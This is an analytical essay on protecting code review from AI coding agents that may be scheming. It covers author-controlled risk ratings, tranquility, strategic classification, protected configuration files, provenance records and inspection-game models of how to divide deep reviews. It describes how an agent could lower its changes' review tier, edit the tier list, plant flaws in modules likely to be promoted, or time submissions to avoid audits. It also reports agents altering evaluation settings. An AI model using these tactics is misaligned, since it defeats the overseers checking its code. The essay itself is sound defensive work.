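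A more selective approach would group changes by the sensitive data they affect. Any change that let a program read salaries would go to the same reviewers as any change that gave new people access to that program's output. These groups would be much smaller, but the company would need a list of its sensitive data and who may see it.

### Stating what must not happen

The other two remedies also need such a list. The guest test works only because somebody wrote down that guests must not see salaries. A person reading the accumulated difference might object to visible salaries without a written rule, but many secrets are less obvious. If the first programmer had added supplier discounts instead of salaries, a reviewer might not know that the company had promised to keep them secret from other suppliers.

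A company can't write down everything it wants to protect, but it can start with the data and powers that put software in the top tier. For the example company, the first rules might cover who can learn a salary, who can change access rights and which releases the deployment tool may install. Rules work better if they describe an outcome rather than a particular screen or function. "Guests cannot learn anyone's salary" would still apply if the company started emailing reports to suppliers, but "the report page hides the salary column from guests" wouldn't cover those emails.

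## Whether the author can influence the rating

The company's tiers have a weakness, because much of the information that determines a change's tier comes from its author. Deep review of the access-control service doesn't help if an author can get a change to that service rated as trivial, just as a rule that guests must not learn anyone's salary doesn't help if the author of a change can delete the rule.

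### Who controls each input

The inputs to a rating differ in how easily an author can alter them:

| Source of the input | Examples | How an author could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| The author | Description, file location, size, entries in an ownership file | By writing something else |
| Independent analysis of the code | The privileged operations the code can reach, the modules that depend on it | By changing what the code does, or by writing code that the analysis can't follow |
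| Records held elsewhere | The permissions a program has in production, provenance records | Only by gaining access to the place that holds them |

Current systems rely heavily on what the author writes. Cloudflare's tiers depend mostly on the size of the change and the file path. Adams and colleagues report that Meta's RADAR checks a human author's job role and on-call duties, which Meta records elsewhere. But it also looks for blocked phrases in the change, excludes files whose names begin or end in certain ways, and skips automated tasks whose names contain certain words, such as "test". Names and phrases are reasonable evidence about honest authors, who have no reason to choose misleading ones.

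Even the author of a change can be uncertain. RADAR first separates human changes from automated ones, but Adams and colleagues acknowledge that people also use AI assistance in changes that count as human. A company that wanted to review AI-written code more closely could not rely on the name attached to a change to identify it.

The company can still use what authors write if it lets that information raise a rating but never lower it. It would work out a tier from each input and assign the highest one. If an agent described a change as a fix to payroll exports, the company could move the change up a tier, but describing it as formatting would have no effect. Some harmless changes would get more review than they need.

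The company should also check that records supposedly kept outside the codebase really are. If the report generator's permissions are in a file in the shared codebase, an agent can propose an edit to them. The company should read the permissions from the production system instead.

### Rating a change without the author's explanation

An author's explanation can mislead a rater even when the rater can see the facts. Claude Code users originally had to approve most commands, and they accepted 93% of requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a second AI model that decides whether to approve commands on the user's behalf. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's messages so the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved something.

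Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. When it could also read the agent's messages and the results of the agent's actions, it did worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Given only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

The example company could treat code changes the same way. Its classifier would receive the task a person assigned and the agent's code with comments removed. Reviewers would get the agent's description after the classifier set the tier, because they need to know what the change is for.

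This removes one source of error but leaves others. Anthropic's classifier still missed 17% of the 52 real cases, and with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to.

### Tranquility

The problem of changeable ratings came up in the Bell–LaPadula model of 1973, which protects military secrets by labelling programs and files with levels of secrecy. No program may read a file above its own level or write to one below it. Biba's integrity rules reverse both restrictions.

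The model's rules compare labels at a given moment. *Reasoning About Security Models* (McLean, 1987) shows why that is not enough with a hypothetical system, System Z. Whenever a program in System Z asks for access to a file, the system lowers every program and file to the lowest level and grants the request. No program ever reads above its level, because only one level is left, so System Z satisfies the model's definition of security while letting every program read every file.

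According to the textbook chapter *Multilevel Security*, Bell replied that System Z cheated, because changing labels was not a valid operation in the model. McLean answered that the model had never ruled it out. The usual repair is to add a tranquility property. Strong tranquility means that labels never change while the system is running, and weak tranquility means that they never change in a way that violates the security policy. The lecture notes *Tranquility and BLP* refer to the "spirit" of the policy, which someone has to interpret.

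The example company could create its own System Z by accident. Its tier list is a short text file that does nothing when opened, so somebody might put the file in the lowest tier. An edit that moved the access-control service down to that tier would then get only a quick look, as would every later change to the service, even if reviewers followed the tier rules exactly.

The tier list therefore belongs in the top tier. It also qualifies under the definition of authority, because anyone who controls the list controls how closely reviewers examine the company's most powerful software. The same applies to the program that reads the list, the instructions for any AI classifier that assigns tiers, the ownership files and the settings for automatic tests. Agents at OpenAI have already changed evaluation settings, so the company can't assume its own agents would leave these files alone.

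Strong tranquility, under which labels never change, would be too rigid for a company whose modules gain authority over time. McLean considered any such model too confining to be practical. Weak tranquility suits code review better. Anyone could raise a module's rating, but lowering one would require deep review.

Ratings that are easy to raise and hard to lower tend to accumulate at the top. *Multilevel Security* describes this problem in systems that raise a program's secrecy level whenever it reads something more secret. Unless these systems are carefully designed, everything ends up in the highest category. They need "trusted subjects" with permission to declassify files, and the company similarly needs a few people with the time and permission to lower ratings that are too high.

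McLean's repair set conditions on each action as well as on its result. In his definition, an action that changes a label may not grant any access in the same step. The company could similarly bar any change from editing both the tier list and code. Reviewers could then judge the new rating separately. This rule would not be enough alone, because someone could lower a rating in one change and exploit it in the next, so lowering a rating would still need deep review.

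### The cost of faking an input

An author can make a dangerous change look harmless under the existing rules even if the tier list is protected. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) analyses this kind of problem as a game. In its opening example, a school learns that children from homes with many books do well. If the school admits children on that basis, parents can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

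In the game, a "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a "Contestant" can then alter the features the rule uses. The Contestant's payoff is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so turning a rejection into an acceptance gains 2. Altering a feature reduces that payoff, so the Contestant does it only if the reduction is less than 2. The Jury wants a rule that still gives the right answers about people's original features after they respond to it.

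Suppose that getting a quick look instead of deep review is worth 2 to a scheming agent with a harmful change. On the same scale, a misleading description costs 0.1 and a smaller change costs 0.4. Removing the privileged operation that the harm depends on costs 5. The outcome depends on which inputs the company uses and how it combines them:

| The company gives a change a quick look if | Cost of qualifying | Would the agent pay it? |
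|---|---|---|
| Either the description or the size looks harmless | 0.1 | Yes |
| Both the description and the size look harmless | 0.5 | Yes |
| The description, the size and an analysis of the code all look harmless | 5.5 | No |

Adding more inputs that are easy to fake helps very little. The company would need 20 inputs as easy to fake as the description to raise the difficulty of influencing the rating to 2, and one input that is hard to fake would help more than all 20.

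The most useful inputs are those an author can't fake without giving up the harm. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network. A spammer there could make a message look innocent by removing its link to malware, but the message would then be pointless. A tool such as Capslock provides such an input when it detects that a change can reach the network. An agent could lower its rating by removing the network access, but then it couldn't send data out. This holds however much the agent wants to cause harm, whereas a fixed loss of 5.5 would not deter an agent that stood to gain 10. The protection fails for code that the analysis can't follow.

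A school that had to select children by the number of books in their homes could raise its requirement. If each book cost 0.05, a family would buy up to 39 to get a child admitted, since 40 would cost as much as admission was worth. The school could require 89 books to select the children whose homes originally had at least 50. But a family that already owned 50 would have to buy another 39. Similarly, stricter limits on a code change's description or size would create work for honest authors, and an agent with more to gain would meet them anyway.

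Keeping the rule secret is another option, but Hardt and colleagues don't consider it robust, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions. An agent that submits hundreds of changes and sees how much review each one gets has many decisions to learn from.

A company can also keep an input that is easy to fake if it verifies enough of what authors write. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds audits to the game. In its example, a rejected loan applicant can qualify by earning a credential, at a cost of 0.6, or by exaggerating their assets, at a cost of 0.2. Being caught leaves the applicant 2 worse off than being accepted. If the lender detects 5% of lies, the expected cost of lying is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, which is less than 0.6, so the applicant lies. At 40%, the expected cost is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.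 The two options cost the same at a detection rate of 20%.

The calculation depends on what the applicant loses when caught, and nobody knows what an AI agent would lose. An agent with a lasting aim might care a great deal if the company stopped using its model, while an agent concerned only with the current task might not care at all. Where possible, verifying an input automatically for every change is safer than relying on deterrence.

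### Risk scores trained on accidents

A machine-learned risk score such as Meta's learns from past changes that caused production incidents, and almost all of those were accidents. So although such a score can combine hundreds of inputs, it may not be harder to mislead deliberately than a short list of rules.

Suppose a company trains a model on a million past changes, of which 1,000 caused accidents and one was sabotage. A model that identified every accident but missed the sabotage would be wrong about only one change in a million, so training would do almost nothing to teach it what sabotage looks like. If nobody had discovered the sabotage, the training data would even label that change as safe.

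The patterns that predict accidental bugs may also make sabotage look safe. Long and complicated changes tend to have more of these bugs, so a model is likely to learn that short, tidy, well-tested changes are safe. A skilled saboteur might write that kind of change out of ordinary caution, without knowing that a score existed.

An author who knows about the score can aim for a low one. Hardt and colleagues link this gaming to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Meta's target of catching 60% of the changes that cause incidents concerns authors who were not trying to avoid detection, so we can't infer from it what share of deliberate flaws the score would catch. The company could make the score harder to exploit by rating each change on the highest score that any of its drafts received.

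The labels are imperfect even when faults are accidental. Adams and colleagues note that developers fix some faults without recording an incident, revert some changes only as a precaution, and may struggle to tell which change caused a problem when several merge close together.

One remedy is to add invented examples of deliberate harm. Anthropic tuned its auto-mode classifier to catch overeager agents and honest mistakes because it had real examples of those. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see models pursuing their own goals. But it tested the classifier on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside a company, many of them disguised, and the classifier missed 5.7%.

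That rate is much lower than the 17% for real overeager actions, but it doesn't show that sabotage is easier to catch than overeagerness. A command that sends private data to a stranger is suspicious in itself, while an overeager action may be dangerous only because the user didn't agree to it. A flaw hidden in ordinary code could be harder to recognise than either. Invented examples also cover only the kinds of harm that somebody thought of.

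The company should therefore use an accident score only to raise a change above the tier its authority requires. A complicated change to the calendar page could get extra attention because it might break something, but a low score could never exempt the access-control service from deep review. Authority has the advantage that the company can estimate how much harm a module could do even without past cases of sabotage to learn from.

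### Protected files in coding tools

Some coding tools already stop agents from freely editing the files that govern them. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the coding agent Codex can normally write only to its current project and to temporary folders. Inside the project, the folders that hold Codex's configuration and the version-control records are read-only.

Claude Code has similar protections. According to Anthropic, when it runs in auto mode, the classifier reviews any attempt to write to a protected path, even if the user has a rule allowing such edits. Claude Code also ignores a project settings file that would turn on auto mode or the mode that skips permission checks. This is sensible, because anyone who can edit the project might be able to edit that file. Anthropic explains that the Claude Code program enforces these permissions, so they don't depend on the model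 following instructions.

Instruction files are harder to deal with because the classifier in auto mode reads the same project instructions, in a file called CLAUDE.md, as the agent it supervises. Anthropic recommends the file for project conventions because it steers both. An author who could change the file without review could therefore influence both. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, recommends in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* treating such files as security-critical and requiring a developer's explicit approval before an agent modifies them.

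These protections cover the tool's own files, and a company has to add its tier list separately. In Codex, it can do this by denying access to that one file, even if the agent may edit the rest of the folder, as OpenAI's *Permissions* explains. But users can turn the protections off with Codex's full-access mode, which has no sandbox, or Claude Code's bypass mode, which allows writes to protected paths. The settings also apply only where the tool is running, so the shared codebase needs its own rules.

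### Required owners

GitHub, a service for storing and reviewing code, lets a company list owners for each file and require an owner to approve any change to that file. GitHub's *About code owners* warns that anyone with write permission can edit the file that lists owners, so that file needs an owner too. GitHub uses the version of the list on the branch the change would merge into, so a change can't remove its own reviewer, but once merged it can affect who reviews later changes.

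Required owners also help with edits that reviewers overlook. OWASP observes that agents often edit files beyond their assigned task, and that reviewers who concentrate on the task miss those edits. If the company's tier list has its own owner, an unexpected edit to it will at least go to someone responsible for that file.

Approval from any one owner is enough, so naming more owners makes approval easier to get. The requirement also can't ensure that an owner reads the change carefully. If the company names an agent's account as an owner, the approval may not come from a person. Mistakes in the CODEOWNERS file can also leave modules without an owner, because GitHub skips lines it can't interpret. The company could guard against this by treating any module without a valid entry as top-tier.

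### Provenance records

Provenance records let the company check that the software it deploys is the software it reviewed. SLSA's build level 3 requires the build platform to keep its signing keys out of reach of a project's own build steps. Otherwise, an agent that wrote those steps could use the keys to sign a false record.

In-toto, a framework for protecting the process that produces software, covers more than the build. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the required steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a step signs a record of the files that went in and came out. Before the software is installed, a checker confirms that every required step took place and that the files leaving one step match those entering the next.

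The example company could make deep review a step in deployment. Its deployment tool would then install a program with top-tier permissions only if a record showed that authorised reviewers had examined that exact version. The required review would depend on where the program was about to run, so an author could not reduce it by describing the program differently.

A valid record of deep review shows that somebody signed off on the code, but it can't show that they understood it or that the code is safe. Jia Tan's signatures were genuine, but XZ Utils was still unsafe. The in-toto plan also has to be in the top tier, because anyone who could rewrite it could remove the review requirement.

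### A rater with no stake in the answer

Somebody still has to settle doubtful ratings, and the author's team may prefer a low one. At Meta, each organisation can set its own thresholds for automatic review, so the people who decide how much review is enough may also be waiting for it. At Boeing, an employee worried that describing MCAS as a new function would bring more certification work. People can prefer less review without wanting a flaw. A company can reduce the pressure for low ratings by giving the final decision to a team whose performance targets don't depend on how fast code merges.

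OpenAI separates these roles in a different setting. When Codex wants to act outside its sandbox, a second agent can decide whether to allow it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that administrators can set a policy for this reviewer that overrides a user's own. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer may still refuse. A company that rates code changes could make exceptions to its ratings equally narrow, so that permission to skip deep review applied to one version of one change.

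However, a separate reviewer may not be independent. The reviewer in Auto-review is itself a Codex agent, and unlike Anthropic's classifier, it reads some of the main agent's messages. If a model had a hidden aim that persisted across tasks, another copy could share it. The company would do better to use a model from another developer and have a person decide the cases that would lower a top-tier rating. OpenAI also cautions that Auto-review's reviewer can make mistakes, particularly in adversarial situations, and that it receives only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary.

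An outside rater usually knows less about the code than its author. If the rater asks the author what the date library is for, the author can influence the rating through the answer. The rater can instead ask for evidence that someone else can confirm, such as which programs load the library in production and what permissions they have.

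## How to divide review when the author responds to it

Even if authors can't influence the ratings, the company still has to decide how many deep reviews each tier gets. Tiers concentrate deep reviews on powerful software, so a scheming agent can work out where nobody is looking closely. Uniform review spreads them evenly, so no area is neglected. To choose between the two, the company has to consider what the agent would do once it knew how the reviews were divided.

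### When the author moves second

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone obeys a rule. The field began with arms control in the 1960s and spread to auditing and environmental surveillance (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection games*, 2002).

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives the example of ticket checks on public transport in Munich. If a ticket costs *f* and the fine for not having one is *b*, a passenger who cares only about money does equally well with or without a ticket when the chance of a check is *f*/*b*. With a €3 ticket and a €60 fine, that chance is 5%. Checking slightly more often makes buying a ticket cheaper than risking the fine.

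In some of these games the inspector moves first, by announcing a plan and keeping to it. Similarly, in Stackelberg security games a defender commits to protecting each target with a certain probability, and an attacker who has learned those probabilities picks the best target. Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games*, give an example with two guards and four targets. The attacker gains 1, 2, 4 or 10 from a successful attack, depending on the target, and loses 1, 4, 4 or 5 from a failed one. The defender's best plan covers the targets 50%, 33%, 50% and 67% of the time, which makes the attacker's expected gain zero at all four. The least valuable target gets more protection than the next one up because the attacker loses so little by failing there.

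For code review, the company is the defender and the agent chooses where to plant a flaw. If the flaw would do harm *h* and the company would catch it with probability *d*, the expected harm is *h*(1 − *d*). An agent that wants to do as much harm as possible picks the change where the expected harm is greatest. The company should therefore divide review so that the highest expected harm of any change is as low as possible.

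The company doesn't need to know whether the agent has worked out how review is divided. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, note that when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the defender's best plan is the same whether or not the attacker can observe it. But the agent must not learn which changes the company has selected for review. According to *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026), randomising helps a defender only because the attacker responds to the probabilities and not to the actual draw. The company should therefore select changes after they are submitted, and review a selected change even if the agent withdraws it.

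### Dividing 150 deep reviews

Suppose a smaller company merges 100 top-tier and 900 low-tier changes a week and has time for 150 deep reviews. Each deep review catches 80% of planted flaws. A flaw in the top tier does 100 units of harm. A flaw in the low tier does the same harm if somebody promotes the module, and none otherwise.

If the company reviews every top-tier change, a flaw there has a 20% chance of surviving, so the expected harm is 20. The other 50 reviews cover 5.6% of the low-tier changes and catch 4.4% of the flaws there. With a promotion chance of 0.1, the expected harm of a low-tier flaw is 0.1 × 100 × 0.956, or about 9.6. The agent can expect to do more harm in the top tier, where the company reviews every change, so tiering works.

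| Promotion chance | Top-tier reviews | Low-tier reviews | Expected harm of a top-tier flaw | Expected harm of a low-tier flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 (uniform) | 135 | 88 | 8.8 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 15 (uniform) | 135 | 88 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 47.8 |
| 0.5 | about 67 | about 83 | 46.3 | 46.3 |

Uniform review does badly in both cases because it catches only 12% of the flaws in the most powerful software. It would be best only if every low-tier module were certain to be promoted, because the tiers would then be equally dangerous.

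Under tiering, the low tier becomes the agent's better target once the promotion chance passes about 21%. At a 50% chance, the agent can expect to do 47.8 units of harm there, and the best possible redivision of reviews lowers that only to 46.3. Moving one review from the top tier to the low tier adds 0.8 units to the expected harm in the top tier but takes less than 0.05 off the low tier, because the review is spread over 900 changes. To lower the expected harm in the low tier to 20 units, the company would have to review 675 of the changes there as well as all 100 in the top tier, which is more than five times its capacity.

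Re-rating modules at promotion can restore the maximum of 20 without changing how review is divided, by cutting the promotion chance back to 0.1. If reviewers examine each module before its promotion and catch 80% of the flaws, a flaw's chance of reaching powerful software falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Ten such reviews a year, at ten hours each, would take 100 hours a year, while the 625 extra reviews a week, at an hour and a half each, would take more than 900 hours a week.

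The company could also look for the modules most likely to be promoted. Suppose only 90 of the 900 low-tier changes affect general-purpose utilities, which have a 0.5 chance of promotion, while the rest affect modules with a 0.1 chance. Assigning about 94 reviews to the top tier and 56 to the utilities would reduce the maximum to 25. Redividing the reviews works much better here because the dangerous group is small, but the company has to predict promotions about as well as the agent can.

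### If reviewers catch fewer flaws

The 80% catch rate is a guess. Companies know something about how often reviewers catch accidental flaws, but very little about deliberate ones. Theory doesn't supply the missing rate either. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives audit policies for agents that respond strategically, but leaves noisy or partial verification as an open problem.

If the true catch rate were 40%, the expected harm of a top-tier flaw would be 60 instead of 20, but the best division of reviews would hardly change. With a promotion chance of 0.1, every top-tier change should get a deep review as long as the catch rate is below about 90%. With a chance of 0.5, moving reviews to the low tier helps only if the catch rate is above about 51%. The company can divide its reviews sensibly without knowing the catch rate, but it can't tell how safe the result is until it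 tests its reviewers with known flaws.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends raising the detection rate or targeting inspections better, rather than hiring more auditors. In its example, an auditor who inspects 8 of 20 controls and detects 80% of the deficiencies in them has a 32% chance of catching any given deficiency. Inspecting 10% more controls would raise that chance as much as a 10% higher detection rate would, so the recommendation depends on automated checks being cheap. Checks that can find well-hidden sabotage may not be. The recommendation fits the company's top tier better, because reviewers already examine every change there and only a higher detection rate can help.

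Uncertainty is also a reason not to balance the tiers too finely. *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) simulated patrols of Boston's harbour. Plans designed for a perfectly rational attacker tended to leave several targets equally attractive, so when patrols departed slightly from the plan, one of those targets was likely to be underprotected. The 67–83 split has the same weakness. It gains about 1.5 units if every estimate is right, but a modest error in the catch rate could eliminate that gain.

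### Authors who try more than once

Suppose the agent plants one flaw a week, rather than a single flaw, until reviewers catch one and the company stops using the agent. In the top tier, an average of 0.25 flaws get through before reviewers catch one, for an expected harm of 25 units. In the low tier, reviewers catch so few that about 19 flaws get through in a 50-week year. Even with a promotion chance of 0.1, their expected harm is about 193 units.

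A persistent agent would therefore prefer the low tier in the case where tiering seemed to work. The company could move reviews there, but rechecking the agent's earlier code would be better. A low-tier flaw does nothing until its module is promoted, so after catching one planted flaw, reviewers could go back through everything the same model had written, starting with the modules closest to promotion. This would remove many of the earlier flaws before they did harm, provided the company had reliable records of which model wrote what.

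Dividing review is also harder when the agent can count the reviews. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), an inspector spreads a limited number of inspections over a larger number of periods, and the inspectee sees each inspection. The game ends when the inspector catches a violation. Suppose there are two periods and one inspection, and the inspectee loses as much by being caught as it gains by succeeding. The inspector should then inspect in the first period only a third of the time, because using the inspection early guarantees that a violation in the second period will succeed.

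The inspector's best plan doesn't depend on how many violations have already succeeded, so a company can follow it without knowing how many flaws it has missed. Von Stengel also finds that if the inspector commits to the plan, the inspectee obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. But if an agent could see that the company had used up its 50 low-tier reviews by Thursday, it could wait until Friday to submit a flawed change. The company could avoid this by giving every low-tier change the same independent chance of selection, or by waiting until just before release to select from the whole week's changes.

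### Whether exposure would deter an agent

An agent that feared being caught might not plant a flaw. In Avenhaus's model, the inspectee obeys the rules if the chance of detection is greater than *g*/(*g* + *l*), where *g* is the gain from an undetected violation and *l* is the loss from being caught.

If a flaw that takes effect is worth 1 to the agent, any loss above 0.25 would deter it in the top tier, where the chance of detection is 80%. In the low tier, with a 4.4% chance of detection and a promotion chance of 0.5, the loss would have to exceed about 11. With a promotion chance of 0.1, a loss of just over 2 would be enough, because the flaw would probably never take effect. Making promotions safer therefore also strengthens deterrence.

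Harsher penalties can deter less than expected, because when violations become less tempting, inspectors have less reason to check. Once they check less often, violations become tempting again. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds this "paradox of penalties" in its model of an AI system and its auditor. In the model, a larger penalty makes the auditor check less often, while the system's rate of good behavior depends only on the auditor's payoffs. A company can avoid the problem by fixing its rate of random review in advance and keeping to it even after months without finding a violation.

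It is also unclear whether today's models respond to deterrents as people do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used AI agents to repeat an experiment in which people contributed tokens to a shared fund. Letting players punish one another raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens but slightly lowered the agents'. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), players risk losing their savings if the group misses a target. When the probability of that loss changed, several models correctly changed how they ranked the choices when asked, but kept contributing the same amount.

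Neither experiment involved an agent with a hidden aim, and a scheming agent presumably cares more about exposure than a model playing with tokens does. Still, the results are a good reason not to count on deterrence. The maximum of 20 in the worked example doesn't depend on deterrence, since it already assumes that the agent goes ahead.

### Patrols in Boston and Los Angeles

Security agencies have used these games for years. In April 2011, the US Coast Guard began scheduling its Boston patrols with PROTECT, a system that chooses patrols at random but sends more of them to valuable targets. By 2016 it was also in use in New York, Los Angeles and Houston, according to Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016).

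Before PROTECT, the Boston patrols followed a weekly pattern, with many on one day and few on another. An and colleagues report that a Coast Guard team playing attackers judged the patrols a better deterrent afterwards, although the Coast Guard had added no boats or crews. Crews also reported more illicit activity. But at around the same time they had received better guidance on how to patrol, and there was no comparison port, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the schedule.

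Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014), in *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, ran a better-controlled test on a Los Angeles Metro line. Over 21 days in 2013, officers checking tickets followed either a schedule from a security game or one made by choosing uniformly at random, without being told which. The game's schedules led to 15.52 captures (warnings, citations and arrests) per half hour, compared with 9.55 for the uniform ones. The officers also chose to depart from the uniform schedules on eight of ten days, but never from the game's schedules.

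Most of the difference came from the number of passengers checked, which was about 97 per half hour with the game's schedules and 61 with the uniform ones. In both cases, about 16% of checks led to a capture. The game's schedules sent officers to busier trains and stations, but the passengers there were no more likely to be evading the fare. A company can't expect the same gain, because a deep review takes just as long in a busy module as in a quiet one. The test was also too short for passengers to learn the patrol pattern, so it provides little evidence about deterrence. But it does show that people will follow a weighted random schedule in practice, and that such a schedule can beat a uniform one.

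### Random review as measurement

Random deep reviews of the low tier also provide information that the tiers can't. The US tax agency, the IRS, mostly audits returns that look suspicious, but it also examines about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year, almost line by line (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*). It uses them to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, to find new kinds of noncompliance and to train the model that flags suspicious returns. In the paper's simulations with IRS data, auditing only the most suspicious returns recovered plenty of money but gave badly biased estimates of total underpayment. Adding even a small share of random audits greatly reduced the bias.

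Wildlife rangers have a similar problem. Their records include only the poaching that patrols detected, so an area nobody visits can look safe (*Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching*, 2018). The developers of PAWS, a system that predicts poaching, tested it by sending rangers to places they had rarely patrolled. In an eight-month trial covering 27 areas, rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre where PAWS had predicted a high threat as where it had predicted a low one (*AI for Social Impact*, 2020). In later tests in Uganda and Cambodia, rangers weren't told which of the selected areas were low, medium or high risk (*Stay Ahead of Poachers*, 2019).

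A company could test its tiers in the same way, by giving reviewers a random sample of changes without naming the tier. For each change, reviewers would record any flaws and work out how much authority the module really had. If 5% of the low-tier sample turned out to run inside powerful software, the company would know its ratings were out of date. It could also follow the sampled modules for a year to estimate the chance of promotion, although that chance would be higher for modules an agent had picked carefully.

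Random review is much worse at measuring sabotage itself. Fifty low-tier reviews a week come to 2,500 a year. If reviewers found no planted flaws in that sample, the company could be 95% confident, allowing for the 80% catch rate, that fewer than about 0.15% of its low-tier changes contained one. But the year's 45,000 low-tier changes could still include more than 60 with planted flaws.

Even when the company has time to spare, these reviews take time that it could spend on the top tier. With a promotion chance of 0.1, the agent's best target is the top tier, so the 50 low-tier reviews don't reduce the maximum of 20. If the company used them to give half of the top-tier changes a second review, and the two reviewers missed flaws independently, the maximum would fall to 12. Keeping ten of the 50 for random low-tier reviews would raise it to 13.6. That increase seems acceptable, because the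 case for concentrating on the top tier depends on the promotion chance, which the company would have to guess without the random low-tier reviews.
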